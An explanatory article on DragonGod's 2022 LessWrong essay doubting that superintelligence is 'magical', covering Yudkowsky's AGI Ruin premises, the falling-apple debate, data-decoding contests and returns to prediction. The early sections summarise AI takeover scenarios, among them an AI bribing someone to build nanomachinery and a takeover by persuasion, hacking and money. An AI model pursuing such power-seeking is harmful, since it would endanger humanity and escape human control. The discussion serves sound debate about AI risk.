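# DragonGod's 2022 LessWrong post "I No Longer Believe Intelligence to Be Magical"

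## What DragonGod stopped believing, and what the post argues

"I No Longer Believe Intelligence to Be 'Magical'" is a short essay on the limits of superintelligence, meaning a mind that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A writer called DragonGod posted it on 10 June 2022 to LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in the dangers of artificial intelligence. DragonGod, whose phrase for superintelligence is "strongly superhuman intelligence", had once assumed that such a mind could do anything the laws of physics allow. In the essay, they explain why they stopped assuming this and what they thought needed investigating instead.

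LessWrong is a site whose stated purpose is learning to reason better. According to the EA Forum, a sister site for the effective altruism movement, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in March 2009 and added essays he had written for an earlier group blog. Yudkowsky has argued for years that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. DragonGod formed a picture of superintelligence from "bingeing" LessWrong in 2017, and they associate that picture with Yudkowsky.

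By June 2022 DragonGod, who also goes by Cinera, was planning a master's degree and then a PhD. According to *Cinera's Home Page* (2023), most of which dates from a couple of months after the essay, they were 24, had just left a job as a web developer, and expected to start a master's in computer science that September.

DragonGod began the essay as a "shortform", LessWrong's format for notes too slight to be posts, and moved it only because it ran past 1,000 words. They warned readers that they held it to the same standards as their Twitter account, and that they would rather publish rough thoughts than none. By June 2025 the essay had received a modest 28 points from readers' votes and 34 comments.

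### The belief and the work it does

DragonGod stopped assuming that "intelligence can do anything not explicitly forbidden by the fundamental laws". That assumption combines two questions that another LessWrong writer later separated in *Where do you lie on two axes of world manipulability?* (2023). The first is whether physics permits a thing at all, given unlimited time and resources. The second is how much time, data, material and trial and error even a superintelligence would need to bring it about. That writer placed Yudkowsky near the top of both scales, as someone who believes that most important things are possible and that a superintelligence would find them fairly easy. The writer thought it was also common on LessWrong to believe that many things are possible but might take too much time or too many resources to achieve. DragonGod moved roughly from Yudkowsky's view to this more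 cautious one.

A commenter under the 2023 post said they use "magical" for people who skip the factories, machines and failed prototypes needed to turn a design into a working device. The word doesn't mean that a claim breaks the laws of physics. Another commenter gave the example of Charles Babbage, who invented a computer but could not build a working one because the workshops of his day could not make parts precisely enough.

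A good part of the case for AI catastrophe depends on something like this belief. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) made that case about as starkly as anyone has. The essay appeared on LessWrong on 5 June, five days before DragonGod's post, which does not mention it. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Most of the essay's list concerns the difficulty of giving such a system safe goals, but several items are premises about what the system could do.

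The first is that human ability is not an upper limit. Yudkowsky points to AlphaZero, a program that passed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. He also expects a much smarter mind to need less evidence than people do. He grants that there are limits, but says they "seem very high". Each bit of data can rule out at most half of the probability spread over the competing hypotheses, so twenty bits could in principle single out one hypothesis in a million.

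Yudkowsky's next premise is closest to the belief DragonGod dropped. He writes that a sufficiently powerful mind with a decent channel to the outside world "will not find it difficult to bootstrap to overpowering capabilities" without relying on human infrastructure. In his standard illustration, an AI emails DNA sequences to a company that ships back proteins, then persuades or bribes someone to mix them in a beaker. The mixture forms a tiny factory, which builds better machinery that ends up in everyone's bloodstream. Yudkowsky bases this on analyses of what nanotechnology could physically attain. His argument also assumes that, with enough intelligence, an AI with an email account could easily attain it.

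He has some evidence for it. Critics used to tell him that even a superintelligence might be unable to work out how proteins fold without planet-sized computers, and then came AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts protein structures. That is a fair point against people who call problems intractable without investigating them. It is weaker support for the beaker story, because AlphaFold 2 learned from a large public collection of structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. LessWrong users were actively discussing the trial-and-error question that week. On 13 June, nsokolsky posted "Contra EY: Can AGI destroy us without trial & error?", which readers voted up to 137 points.

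In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky also expects capability to rise fast, as it did for humans, who took up farming some 40,000 years into a 50,000-year span and then produced most of their technology in a burst. He uses the word "magic" himself. He writes that people in the thirteenth century who were shown the full design of an air conditioner still would not see why the air comes out cold, because the machine exploits regularities they have never heard of. A superintelligence's plans might look like that to us. This is magic relative to what the onlooker knows, which is compatible with DragonGod's point that intelligence requires resources and has limits. Yudkowsky also writes that a superintelligence might do no better than a person at tic-tac-toe. Extra intelligence doesn't help in a game that simple, but he expects it to help a great deal in a domain as complicated and poorly understood as the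 human mind.

DragonGod's side also risks treating "that sounds like magic" as an argument. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* (2025), another LessWrong post, opens by granting that no mind can override physics, then gives examples of people doing things that look impossible. In one, Trevor Rainbolt looked at a photograph of nothing but blue sky and correctly said it was taken in Indonesia. A video of successes leaves out the misses, but the feeling that a feat is impossible is still poor evidence that nobody can do it.

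The case for catastrophe depends less on the old belief than it might seem, because doubts about beakers and nanofactories don't rule out a takeover by persuasion, hacking and money. A commenter on the 2023 post observed that a digital dictatorship would need no new technology. If the world is easy to take over by such means, an AI could be dangerous long before it could do everything physics allows.

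### The argument in order

DragonGod opens with an example recalled from memory, in which a superintelligence deduces the laws of physics from film of a falling apple. They later acknowledged in a correction that they had misremembered it. They argue that the laws of physics, computer science, information theory and mathematical optimisation together determine what a mind can do.

The post doesn't explain the items on its list, but the explanations are not hard to supply. Physics limits how fast signals travel and how much energy a machine can draw. Computer science classifies problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows as they get larger, and for some it grows so quickly that no realistic machine would finish. Information theory limits how far a given amount of data can narrow down the possibilities, and optimisation theory studies how to find the best option when only a few can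 be tested. Perfect chess breaks no law of physics, so someone who checked plans against physics alone would count it as within reach, but finding it by exhaustive search would take more steps than any computer could complete.

Appealing to computer science is difficult because it provides few firm limits. Many problems that look hopeless are hopeless only for the methods found so far, and one would expect a superintelligence to be good at finding better methods.

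These laws set only an outer limit. DragonGod is more interested in how much it takes to get closer to that limit, and uses the economic idea of marginal returns, meaning the extra output from one more unit of an input. Returns diminish when each extra unit adds less than the one before, as when the first bag of fertiliser might double a harvest and the tenth hardly change it. Diminishing returns don't always imply a ceiling. If successive units add 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total slowly grows past any number, but if they add 1, 1/10, 1/100 and so on, it never reaches 1.12. DragonGod uses "sharply diminishing" for this steeper fall, in which each unit adds much less than the one before.

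DragonGod's main question is how much real-world capability, or power to bring about results, a given amount of intelligence provides. They propose to measure that capability in money. They work through one case, an insurance seller who gets better at predicting, and conclude that the returns to better prediction diminish sharply. They acknowledge that this doesn't settle the question, because prediction is only one part of intelligence. Someone would have to repeat the analysis for planning, deduction, induction, forming new concepts and several other abilities, and then for general intelligence as a whole.

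After discussing what intelligence can achieve, DragonGod asks how much smarter a system gets with more computational resources. These include the computing power for training and running the system, as well as data, memory, bandwidth and energy. DragonGod also asks how much smarter systems get when an AI uses its intelligence to improve its own design or build a successor.

The returns to computing and the returns to intelligence multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each further step in intelligence takes ten times as much computing as the last and yields a tenth as much real-world power. The power gained per unit of computing then falls a hundredfold at every step. This is why DragonGod writes that if the returns to computing also diminish sharply, things look "that much bleaker" for anyone hoping to reach great capability by adding computing. Reinvested intelligence could break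 the pattern if each improved system reduced the computing needed for the next step. Much of the dispute over runaway AI is about whether it would.

DragonGod wants these questions answered separately for different ranges of ability, which they call "relevant cognitive intervals". Humans are the yardstick because they were the only known general intelligence. The intervals are subhuman to near-human, near-human to beginner, beginner to median professional, median professional to expert, expert to superhuman, and superhuman to strongly superhuman. This split is sensible because the great value of turning a beginner into a competent surgeon is a poor guide to the value of surpassing the best surgeon alive.

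But the post names these intervals without saying how long they are. Whether returns diminish depends on how one measures the input, and there is no agreed scale for comparing the distance from median professional to expert with the distance from expert to superhuman. Changing the relative lengths of those intervals can make a flattening curve steepen instead. DragonGod chooses a scale for predictive accuracy but has none for general intelligence, so their biggest question does not yet have a definite answer.

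### How firmly DragonGod meant it

DragonGod expects returns to real-world capability to diminish "significantly or sharply" for many cognitive abilities across some of the intervals, and suspects the same of the returns from computing and from reinvested intelligence. They think strongly superhuman intelligence would take "herculean effort". They also doubt that a hardware overhang, meaning computing power already in place that a new AI method could use at once, would be enough to produce it. Because the forecast covers only "many" abilities and "some" intervals, it is compatible with steep gains elsewhere, and it is hard to name a single observation that would refute it.

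DragonGod does not claim that superintelligence is impossible, or that AI is safe. They call their reasoning "armchair style thinking" and write that they do not plan to rely on their suspicions. The post ends with questions they hoped to work on in their master's and PhD.

The original shortform was a little bolder than the post. In it, DragonGod wrote that they "no longer think" getting to superintelligence would be as easy as having an AI improve itself or scaling up the resources. In the post they are "much less confident" that it would necessarily be that easy, which allows that it still might be. They also added an exception for competition between agents, where better prediction may remain useful for longer. This concedes more than it seems to, because the scenario in *AGI Ruin* is a conflict between an AI and humanity. One edit made a claim firmer, changing "It sounds like" superintelligence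 would take herculean effort to "Currently, I think" it would.

After giving up the old belief, DragonGod still worried about AI and still thought the future could be radically different. A couple of months later, Cinera wrote on the home page that getting safely through the development of transformative AI may be the most important project of the century, and that the world economy might double several times a year. They hoped to work on the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems behave, partly because a more capable agent would be no better able to violate a theorem. The June essay also held that intelligence has limits, and here those limits are a source of safety. In a later comment, DragonGod still attributed most of the catastrophic risk from AI to superhuman systems that act on their own.

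DragonGod did go on to study theoretical computer science in the United Kingdom, and their profile includes 2023 questions about self-improvement in modern AI and how efficiently brains learn from data. Around 2025, though, they were planning a PhD not directly connected to AI safety. Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, has noticed the same gap in the research and complained that "almost nobody" is working out how quickly very capable systems could develop particular technologies. It suggests fixing some assumptions, such as an AI that could stand in for a remote worker and runs on a single high-end chip, and then estimating how long that AI would take to develop the technology, or what resources it would need.

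## How much a mind could learn from a picture of a falling apple

DragonGod misremembered their opening example. They recalled Yudkowsky saying that a superintelligence could work out physics from one frame of film of a falling apple, and called this "somewhere between deeply magical and utter nonsense". They wrote that nobody had shown that even a perfect reasoner could pick out Newton's mechanics from one frame, and they doubted that one frame held enough information to do it even in theory.

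The passage they half remembered comes from *That Alien Message*, a parable Yudkowsky published in 2008. In it, he writes that a superintelligence hooked up to a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. The theory would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis", since Newton's might rank above it, but the machine would be seriously considering it. The machine "might guess it from the first frame" if it saw how a blade of grass bends.

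The commenter who supplied the quotation thought a superintelligence, or a thousand years of Einstein-level thinking, could easily derive Newtonian mechanics from three frames, but was less sure about the grass. DragonGod added the passage to the post and apologised for not looking it up, but still disagreed, though less strongly. They left the mistaken paragraph in place because people had already replied to it.

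The correction changes the question considerably, because it is much easier to list a theory as a candidate than to have grounds to believe it. People on both sides of the later argument often confused the two.

### The story the apple comes from

In the story, humanity has an average IQ of 140 and the stars begin to flicker in a pattern, one bit per second. After a month and a half, people have received 4,194,304 bits, about half a megabyte, which form a grid of 512 by 256 cells. After ten years of work, they have two main theories: the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, or it is a cellular automaton, a pattern that evolves cell by cell under a fixed rule. The second grid fits small movements in the five-dimensional space, which rules out the automaton theory. The third shows how the movements speed up or slow down and forces a major revision. By the fifth, the picture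 looks almost exactly as the physicists expect.

Yudkowsky wrote this against people who say there is a limit to what anyone can deduce from a given amount of data. He accepts the limit but puts it very high, as he later did in *AGI Ruin*. His benchmark is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express. Before seeing the data, it gives each hypothesis a starting probability, called a prior. The priors follow Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits. Simplicity means program length, and each extra bit roughly halves a hypothesis's prior. A theory 20 bits longer than its rival therefore starts out about a million times less likely, and has to make up the difference by predicting the data better.

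The method also requires infinite computing power, so no real machine could run it. Yudkowsky says he would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence will never come close to using its data efficiently.

His fictional humans have some advantages that a mind alone with a webcam would lack. They already know physics, cryptography and centuries of mathematics, and they spend decades on a handful of frames. Even in the story, a few pictures do not teach them enough to act on. Before taking over the aliens' world, they read the aliens' physics papers, "learning far more from their experiments than they had".

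### One image and nothing else

The longest exchange under DragonGod's post was about the misremembered version, which has a single frame. The commenter faul_sname thought that inferring physics from that frame was "barely superhuman", and that a patient programmer with a decent computer could manage the first steps.

Suppose the mind receives 1,572,864 bytes with no explanation. The values nearly repeat every 3 bytes, and again every 1,024 triplets, which suggests a grid 1,024 cells wide and 512 high with three numbers in each cell. The mind tries simple programs that might produce such a grid, including one that projects shapes in 3D space onto a flat surface. A reddish sphere, a green plane below it, a blue plane above and a bright sphere for the sun would give a rough picture of an apple falling onto a lawn. The sphere's shading follows from the geometry, whereas a flat drawing of a red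 circle would need separate instructions for it, so the 3D description keeps improving for longer than the flat one as the mind adjusts it.

Once further adjustments stop helping, the mind studies the difference between its best scene and the real image. Coloured fringes along the edges might show that a lens bends the light in the three colour channels by different amounts. From there, faul_sname hoped the mind could infer the spectrum of sunlight and, with a sensitive enough sensor, the lines that hydrogen leaves in it. They weren't sure whether this would lead to all of physics or only to something like Newtonian mechanics. The later steps look much weaker than the early ones, because an ordinary camera reduces all the light at each point to three numbers.

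One commenter called this "totally absurd" and said that human priors were doing "an insane amount of work". A mind that had never seen anything would seem to have no reason to suppose that its grid showed a 3D world. faul_sname answered that a ray tracer, a program that draws 3D scenes by following rays of light, needs only geometry and linear algebra. Yudkowsky argues similarly in the story that mathematicians who had never seen a 3D space would still have invented projections. That is a reasonable answer about geometry, but it doesn't apply to "temperature" or "hydrogen", which people arrived at by handling matter.

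Another commenter, who knew about decoding data from hardware, argued that finding structure in data is different from knowing what the data means. Anyone can compress a megabyte of readings from a machine's sensors, and so find patterns in it, without learning what the readings measure. Four bytes that change slowly might be one number or two. They might record a distance, or a raw voltage that becomes a temperature only with the right calibration table. faul_sname suspected that predicting a stream of data and understanding it are mostly the same thing, but in this example someone could predict the readings without understanding them.

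More data of the same kind doesn't always help. People who decode unknown file formats usually have the software that writes them, so they change one setting, save the file and see which bytes differ. Each experiment rules out hypotheses, while someone who can only watch may never get the data needed to tell them apart. This seems to be the sceptics' best argument, but it applies much less to an AI that can run experiments, or ask people to run them, than to one locked in a room with a single photograph.

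The sceptic's case against decoding the image at all was weaker. If each pixel takes up 64 bits, there are 1,953 ways to divide those bits among three colour channels, 39,711 among four and 595,665 among five. A defender proposed trying plausible formats first and choosing the image width that makes vertically adjacent pixels most alike. The sceptic objected that a picture and its mirror image score equally well, and that there are vastly more possible images than possible scores. But a mind that recovered the mirror image would still have nearly everything in the scene. And the decoder only has to choose among different readings of one file, not among all possible images. The defender conceded that they couldn't say whether the plausible formats were few enough to search.

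### What a blind search would cost

Another commenter estimated the size of the search. A very compact ray tracer fits in about 64 bytes, or 512 bits, and there are 2^512 programs of that length, roughly 10^154. If every atom in the universe tested one program per nanosecond for 100 billion years, the roughly 10^80 atoms would run some 3 × 10^107 tests, enough to cover every program up to 44.6 bytes long. Each extra byte multiplies the number of programs by 256, so that many tests would cover only about one in 10^46 of the 64-byte programs.

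Under more modest assumptions about computing power, with every atom in the Milky Way working for 100 years and each program taking a million atom-seconds to check, the search would cover programs up to about 30 bytes long. Even then, the mind would have only the ray tracer. It would still have to find the description of the scene, and with only one image, it couldn't search for the two separately.

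faul_sname had never proposed going through every string of bytes. They imagined writing down a million ideas about what a grid might represent, then building and tuning a model for each. Another commenter added that a search can favour whatever is mathematically elegant, and that going from a 2D grid to a projection of 3D space is a small step once one has the idea of dimensions. The arithmetic supports them up to a point. An idea that ranks among a reasoner's first million costs at most 20 bits to pick out, against 512 for the raw program.

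The saving comes entirely from the ranking, so the question is again where a good ranking comes from. The commenter who did the calculation thought humans needed so little searching because they got ray tracers from physics, after seeing far more evidence than one picture. Someone else said that the laws of modern physics are short when written as mathematics, so a search in order of length would reach them fairly early. But the mind couldn't tell that it had found them until it had worked out what they predict for an apple, which takes an enormous amount of computing.

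### Two files from imaginary aliens

On 27 June 2022, seventeen days after DragonGod's post, a LessWrong user announced "Contest: An Alien Message", which would supply some experimental evidence on this question. Readers got a mysterious file, supposedly emailed by a friend at NASA, and had two weeks to work out together what process had made it.

The file held 2,095 numbers. The first three are 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5, and a short rule produces the rest. Each step looks at the next two unused numbers. If both are smaller than 2, ignoring minus signs, the step adds three numbers to the list: their product plus 1, then the two differences from subtracting each from the other. Otherwise, it adds half of the first number and leaves the second unused. The fourth number is 0.65, half of 1.3, and the sixth is −0.5 × 0.65 + 1, or 0.675.

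A user called gjm recognised the bytes as a standard computer format for decimals and noticed that numbers were often followed by their own negatives. Another user, harfe, saw that some numbers were half of earlier ones, and within two days had posted a program that reproduced the file exactly. The organiser took the quick solution as evidence that intelligence can make sense of strange data, provided the data has some structure. They also thought the puzzle had been too easy, because the format was common and the file recorded every step of the process instead of a few measurements from something larger. The commenter with the sensor example was disappointed, because they had been arguing about files in awkward formats and had specifically excluded trivial ones.

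*Challenge: A Much More Alien Message* followed soon afterwards, with a file from a program about as short as the earlier contest's solution. The program used only whole numbers, simple logic and lists, but took nearly ten minutes to run. Its maker said they would be "shocked if anyone solved this one", and that part of the point was to show how hard it is for people to infer even fairly simple programs. In the earlier contest, each number depended in a simple way on one or two others, so solvers could find the rule piece by piece. When that isn't possible, even a short rule can be hopeless to find. The first contest's organiser noted that the output of a cryptographic random number generator would make the task nearly impossible. Whether a mind could infer physics from a falling apple therefore depends on whether the laws of nature can be found piece by piece, as well as on how short they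 are.

The sceptic with the sensor example set a test that summer, "Eavesdropping on Aliens: A Data Decoding Challenge". It was relevant to a prediction by faul_sname, who had said they could take a large file with real structure and no tricks and write a program that stored it in less space than the compression tool gzip. faul_sname had also said the program would visibly contain information about how the data was organised.

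This file was more than a megabyte and held a photograph of a bismuth crystal. The sceptic had passed the photograph through a simulated camera sensor that records only one colour at each point, stored each value in 24 bits, added random noise, and split everything into six-bit groups. Each group had an extra error-detecting bit, and headers came before the image.

One solver, who had already made a start, produced a good colour image in an evening, good enough for an image search to find the original stock photo. They also worked out the error-checking bits and the rough layout of the headers, and by the next morning they had the formula for the noise. A recognisable picture had appeared even when solvers grouped the bits wrongly and skipped most of the data, though the sceptic had expected people to struggle with the transmission format before they could see anything. The sceptic admitted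 that most of the difficulty is over once someone can tell what the picture shows.

On compression, they agreed that faul_sname's claim about size was "obviously met". But faul_sname had also expected the best program to build a model of the scene, draw it and correct the errors, and that didn't happen. The solver's best specialised method shrank the image data to 712,439 bytes, and a general-purpose compressor reached 713,248 after the solver rearranged the data. Noise accounted for about 465,000 of those bytes. The solver said that a 3D model of the crystal would take up more bytes than it saved for one picture, but might save more than it took up for dozens or hundreds taken from different angles.

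So the tests support the early steps of faul_sname's argument, but not the step from an image to a 3D world or from there to physics. They also overstate how much can be inferred from the data alone, because the decoders already knew about camera sensors and error-checking bits and could recognise a crystal with human eyes. The solver complained that the supposedly alien data was "way too human", and it even contained traces of JPEG compression.

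### Why the apple doesn't pick out gravity

titotal, a computational physicist, skipped the decoding problem in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). They let the machine see the images and asked what it could conclude. They grant that the first few frames would teach it a great deal. Two views of a slightly turned apple could reveal solid objects in three dimensions, and a third frame could suggest acceleration. After that the returns fall quickly, because frame 21 mostly repeats what the first 20 showed. DragonGod's worry about the number of bits was slightly off target for the same reason. A photograph contains millions of bits, but few of them concern gravity. A 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on tells you no more than a cheap one.

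Under Newton's law, all masses attract each other, but a webcam pointed at two falling apples shows them moving down side by side, with no visible pull between them. For two apples of 0.1 kilograms half a metre apart, the attraction is about 2.7 × 10^−12 newtons, which would move each apple roughly a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal gives a tenth of that distance, apparently having forgotten to divide by the mass.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the eighteenth century, but he did it with an experiment designed for the purpose, using a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out draughts.

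Simpler explanations fit the video. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. To prefer Newton's account, the machine would have to suppose that an object about 10^25 times heavier than the apple lies out of shot, with its centre millions of times further away than anything in view. It would also need to know how the force changes with distance, which a webcam cannot measure. The evidence that favoured Einstein over Newton was even subtler, such as a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century. At the end of the essay, titotal reveals that the apple and the grass were computer graphics, made with software that used neither theory of gravity.

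This is convincing against the claim titotal set out to refute, that the machine would give Newton's theory a high probability and Einstein's a "decently high" one. Yudkowsky's own claim is weaker. titotal acknowledges the milder reading, on which the machine merely invents the equations, and answers that a monkey at a typewriter could do that too. But unlike the monkey, a mind that kept general relativity among its leading few thousand candidates would know which experiments to do next.

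Einstein's reasoning also gives Yudkowsky's claim some support. Einstein started from the facts that all objects fall alike and that someone in a closed cabin can't tell gravity from acceleration, so the parallel apples and the spaceship are clues to general relativity as well as problems for Newton. But they don't show that mass causes the effect, or how strongly. As Yudkowsky worded it, the claim about the third frame is just about defensible for a mind that already has the mathematics, but the blade of grass seems to be there for rhetorical effect.

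titotal expects a real AI to have far more to work with than two frames, and doubts that its limits in this case will reassure anyone. Their broader claim is that some deductions need the right observations and equipment, however clever the reasoner.

### A network that learned orbits without learning gravity

Plenty of clean data doesn't guarantee that a model will learn the underlying law either. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, on simulated planetary orbits. It became very good at predicting where planets would go next. The researchers then trained it a little further to output the force acting on a planet, which should have been easy if it had learned Newton's law. But the formula that best described its answers was nonsensical and changed from one sample of solar systems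 to another.

This is evidence against faul_sname's suspicion that good prediction and understanding are usually the same thing. The network seems to have learned shortcuts that worked for orbits and little else. It was also a small, specialised system, and nothing in its training rewarded it for finding one short law that covered every case. Solomonoff induction would have strongly favoured such a law, and a human physicist would have looked for one. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about the limits of a superintelligence, but it does show that abundant data are not enough to give a system a preference for simple laws, even when the law fits on one line.

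## Whether better prediction keeps buying more power

A mind that predicts well still has to turn its predictions into results. DragonGod's insurance example deals with that step.

DragonGod measures accuracy by the error rate, counting each tenfold cut in errors as an equal step, such as going from 90% to 99% or from 99% to 99.9%. They measure power in money because people can exchange it for most other kinds of power, and they invite suggestions of other measures that might give different results.

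Suppose a policy pays out $1,000,000 if some event happens, and the customer will pay at most $100,000 for it. The insurer's maximum expected profit is $100,000 minus $1,000,000 times the chance of a claim. An insurer who is 90% confident that the event won't happen expects to make nothing. The expected profit rises to $90,000 at 99% confidence, $99,000 at 99.9% and $99,900 at 99.99%. The successive gains are $90,000, $9,000 and $900, which is why DragonGod calls the returns "sharply diminishing".

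DragonGod's formula starts one step earlier, with the move from 0% to 90%. This gains $900,000 by turning an expected loss of $900,000 into zero. But an insurer who was certain of a claim would refuse to sell the policy, so nobody would collect that first gain.

### Where the diminishing returns come from

With a fixed price and a single policy, the insurer can never make more than $100,000. They make nothing at 90%, so all later improvements combined can add at most that amount. Anything with a ceiling would show the same pattern. The example shows that earnings from predicting one event are limited, but it shows little about prediction in general.

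DragonGod chose insurance partly because it scales to any amount of capital, but left that scaling out of the calculation. Suppose instead that the insurer can bear total expected claims of $100,000. At a 10% risk, one policy uses up the whole amount. At 1%, the insurer can sell ten policies, and at 0.1%, it can sell a hundred.

| Chance of no claim | Expected profit on one policy | Policies for $100,000 of expected claims | Expected profit on all of them |
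|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $0 | 1 | $0 |
| 99% | $90,000 | 10 | $900,000 |
| 99.9% | $99,000 | 100 | $9,900,000 |
| 99.99% | $99,900 | 1,000 | $99,900,000 |

Now each step is worth about ten times as much as the one before. This version is generous too, because it assumes that a hundred customers would each pay $100,000 to insure against an expected loss of $1,000. If competition pushed the price of the safer policies down to twice the expected claims, the insurer would make $100,000 from either the ten policies or the hundred, and the extra step would be worth nothing. Whether the returns fall, rise or vanish depends on what one assumes about the market.

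The example also treats confidence as accuracy. An insurer who becomes 99% confident that a client won't make a claim, when the real risk is 10%, expects to make $90,000 but on average makes nothing. Better prediction helps the insurer choose among clients, though it doesn't make any of them safer. If ten of 100 clients will make a claim, an insurer who can't tell which ones takes in $10 million and pays it all out. One who could identify the ten would turn them away and make $9 million from the rest.

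### Bets that nobody could make before

One commenter objected that people who get much smarter find new bets rather than making slightly more money on their existing ones. In these new bets, they can be 99% sure of something that used to be a coin toss. They also find new things to do with matter.

Another commenter imagined giving a quiz from a children's counting book to an average maths undergraduate and to Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians. Both would get everything right, which would make mathematical skill seem to have sharply diminishing returns. Similarly, a human might be 99.999% accurate about where a banana is and a chimpanzee 99%, so the human would get only slightly more food. The human advantage lies in questions chimpanzees cannot ask, such as how well copper conducts electricity.

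The same commenter thought reality was "full of step functions", where a small difference in ability separates failure from success. Finding the proof that there are infinitely many primes takes someone from having basically no idea whether it's true to being certain. A rocket either works or explodes, so engineers who were 10% stupider would not have achieved 90% as much in going to the moon.

The quiz is a good reply to the insurance example, which is also a test with a maximum score. The step functions are less decisive. On a step function, extra ability helps only when it crosses a threshold, so the overall returns depend on how many valuable problems lie just beyond what people can do now, which the commenter didn't estimate. The steps can also be less steep than they look. Mathematicians have good numerical evidence for the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers,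 even though no one has proved it. A weaker team of rocket engineers might still reach the moon after blowing up more rockets, in which case the smarter team's advantage would be saving time and money.

DragonGod replied that they knew about new bets and had only been illustrating the returns within one field. They said that getting better at prediction in one field might not improve it in another, and asked for evidence either way. Someone suggested Gato, a Google system trained on many kinds of task, but wasn't sure which side it supported. DragonGod was more cautious in this reply than in the post, where they had expected the insurance result to carry over to prediction across fields with minor adjustments.

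An AI may not need skill in one field to carry over to others if its makers can train it on each field separately. A commenter on *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* compared such an AI to a superhero who can copy the abilities of anyone they see and use them all at once. The commenter thought one must either name a human ability that AI will never have or accept that AI could become "insanely powerful". Another reader asked why anyone should expect an AI to collect so many abilities, and whether any very smart humans had done so. Humans are a doubtful guide to what an AI could learn, because one person has only a lifetime to practise, while a company can train one model on the work of millions of people.

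### Being better than a rival

DragonGod's exception for competition applies where the winner takes everything, and insurance shows why accuracy stays valuable there. Suppose two insurers compete for the same 100 clients. The one with slightly better estimates can offer the safe clients a lower price and leave the risky ones to its rival, which may lose money despite being nearly as accurate. Because the gap between the two matters, an improvement that would be worth $900 to an insurer alone in the market could decide who stays in business. Military planning and financial trading are similar.

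A commenter defending another LessWrong post, *against intelligence*, argued that intelligence works *only* in contests against other intelligence, and that these contests favour whoever is already dominant. The commenter's example was that a superintelligence could not profit by phoning everyone in the world, because so many people have tried this that phone networks now block mass calls. The commenter also expected spam filters to be just as clever as a superintelligence by the time one exists. The claim that intelligence works only against other intelligence is too strong, since a vaccine helps people without outwitting anybody. It is reasonable to hope that spam filters will keep up, but that depends on defenders getting AI about as good as the attacker's in time.

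### Tasks with many steps

In some tasks, unlike in the insurance example, each gain in accuracy adds more than the last, even without a rival. If a task has *n* steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. Someone will therefore complete a task of ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps half the time. That length is about 7 steps at 90% accuracy per step, 69 at 99%, and 693 at 99.9%. Each of these increases in accuracy, which DragonGod treats as equal, makes the task about ten times longer.

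*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that short tests make AI progress look slower than it is. Suppose a model's error rate per step halves every seven months, from 1% to 0.5% to 0.25%. Its score on a short test rises by half a percentage point and then by a quarter of one, which looks like a slowdown, but the length of task it can complete doubles each time.

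The researchers also ran an experiment in which they gave language models a list of common five-letter words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The models had all the information and the method they needed, so the only difficulty was to keep going without a mistake.

All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, was getting fewer than half of its runs right. With a steady 99% accuracy per turn, it would not have fallen that low until turn 69. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, and the gains from size did not seem to shrink, although the comparison included at most four sizes of any model.

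Accuracy fell during the task partly because a model's earlier errors led to more errors. When the researchers put more errors into a model's earlier answers, it made more errors later on. Larger models still had this problem. Models trained to reason before they answer did not, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers also measured the longest sum each model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. It was 2,176 numbers for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

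A few lines of ordinary code would add up these numbers without mistakes, and Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. The formula also underestimates success in work where people can notice and fix errors, as programmers do. Still, it is a clear counterexample to the idea that returns to accuracy must diminish. But a task with ten times as many steps need not be worth ten times as much money.

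### What intelligence has to wait for

In 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked almost the same question as DragonGod. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposes that people talk about "the marginal returns to intelligence" as economists talk about the returns to labour or land. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Similarly, the insurer with one policy to sell gains little from better predictions, because it has nothing else to use them on.

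Amodei lists five things that intelligence may have to wait for or work around. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and many experiments have to be done in sequence. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have many ideas and too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic. People impose constraints through laws, clinical trials and reluctance to change their habits. Physical laws set limits that no one can get around.

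Chaotic systems give a third kind of curve, between those of the insurance policy and the long task. In these systems, small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. If they grow tenfold every five days, each tenfold improvement in measurement precision adds five days of useful forecast. The returns per step stay constant on DragonGod's scale, but each step may be far harder than the last. Amodei expects even an extremely powerful AI to predict such systems only marginally further ahead.

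He expects more intelligence to keep helping. He thinks a few discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, account for most progress in biology, and that many more talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often. His evidence is that the same people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck, and that many came later than they could have. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. He also expects greater intelligence to make it possible to get around some obstacles over time, for example by replacing slow animal experiments with tests on cells.

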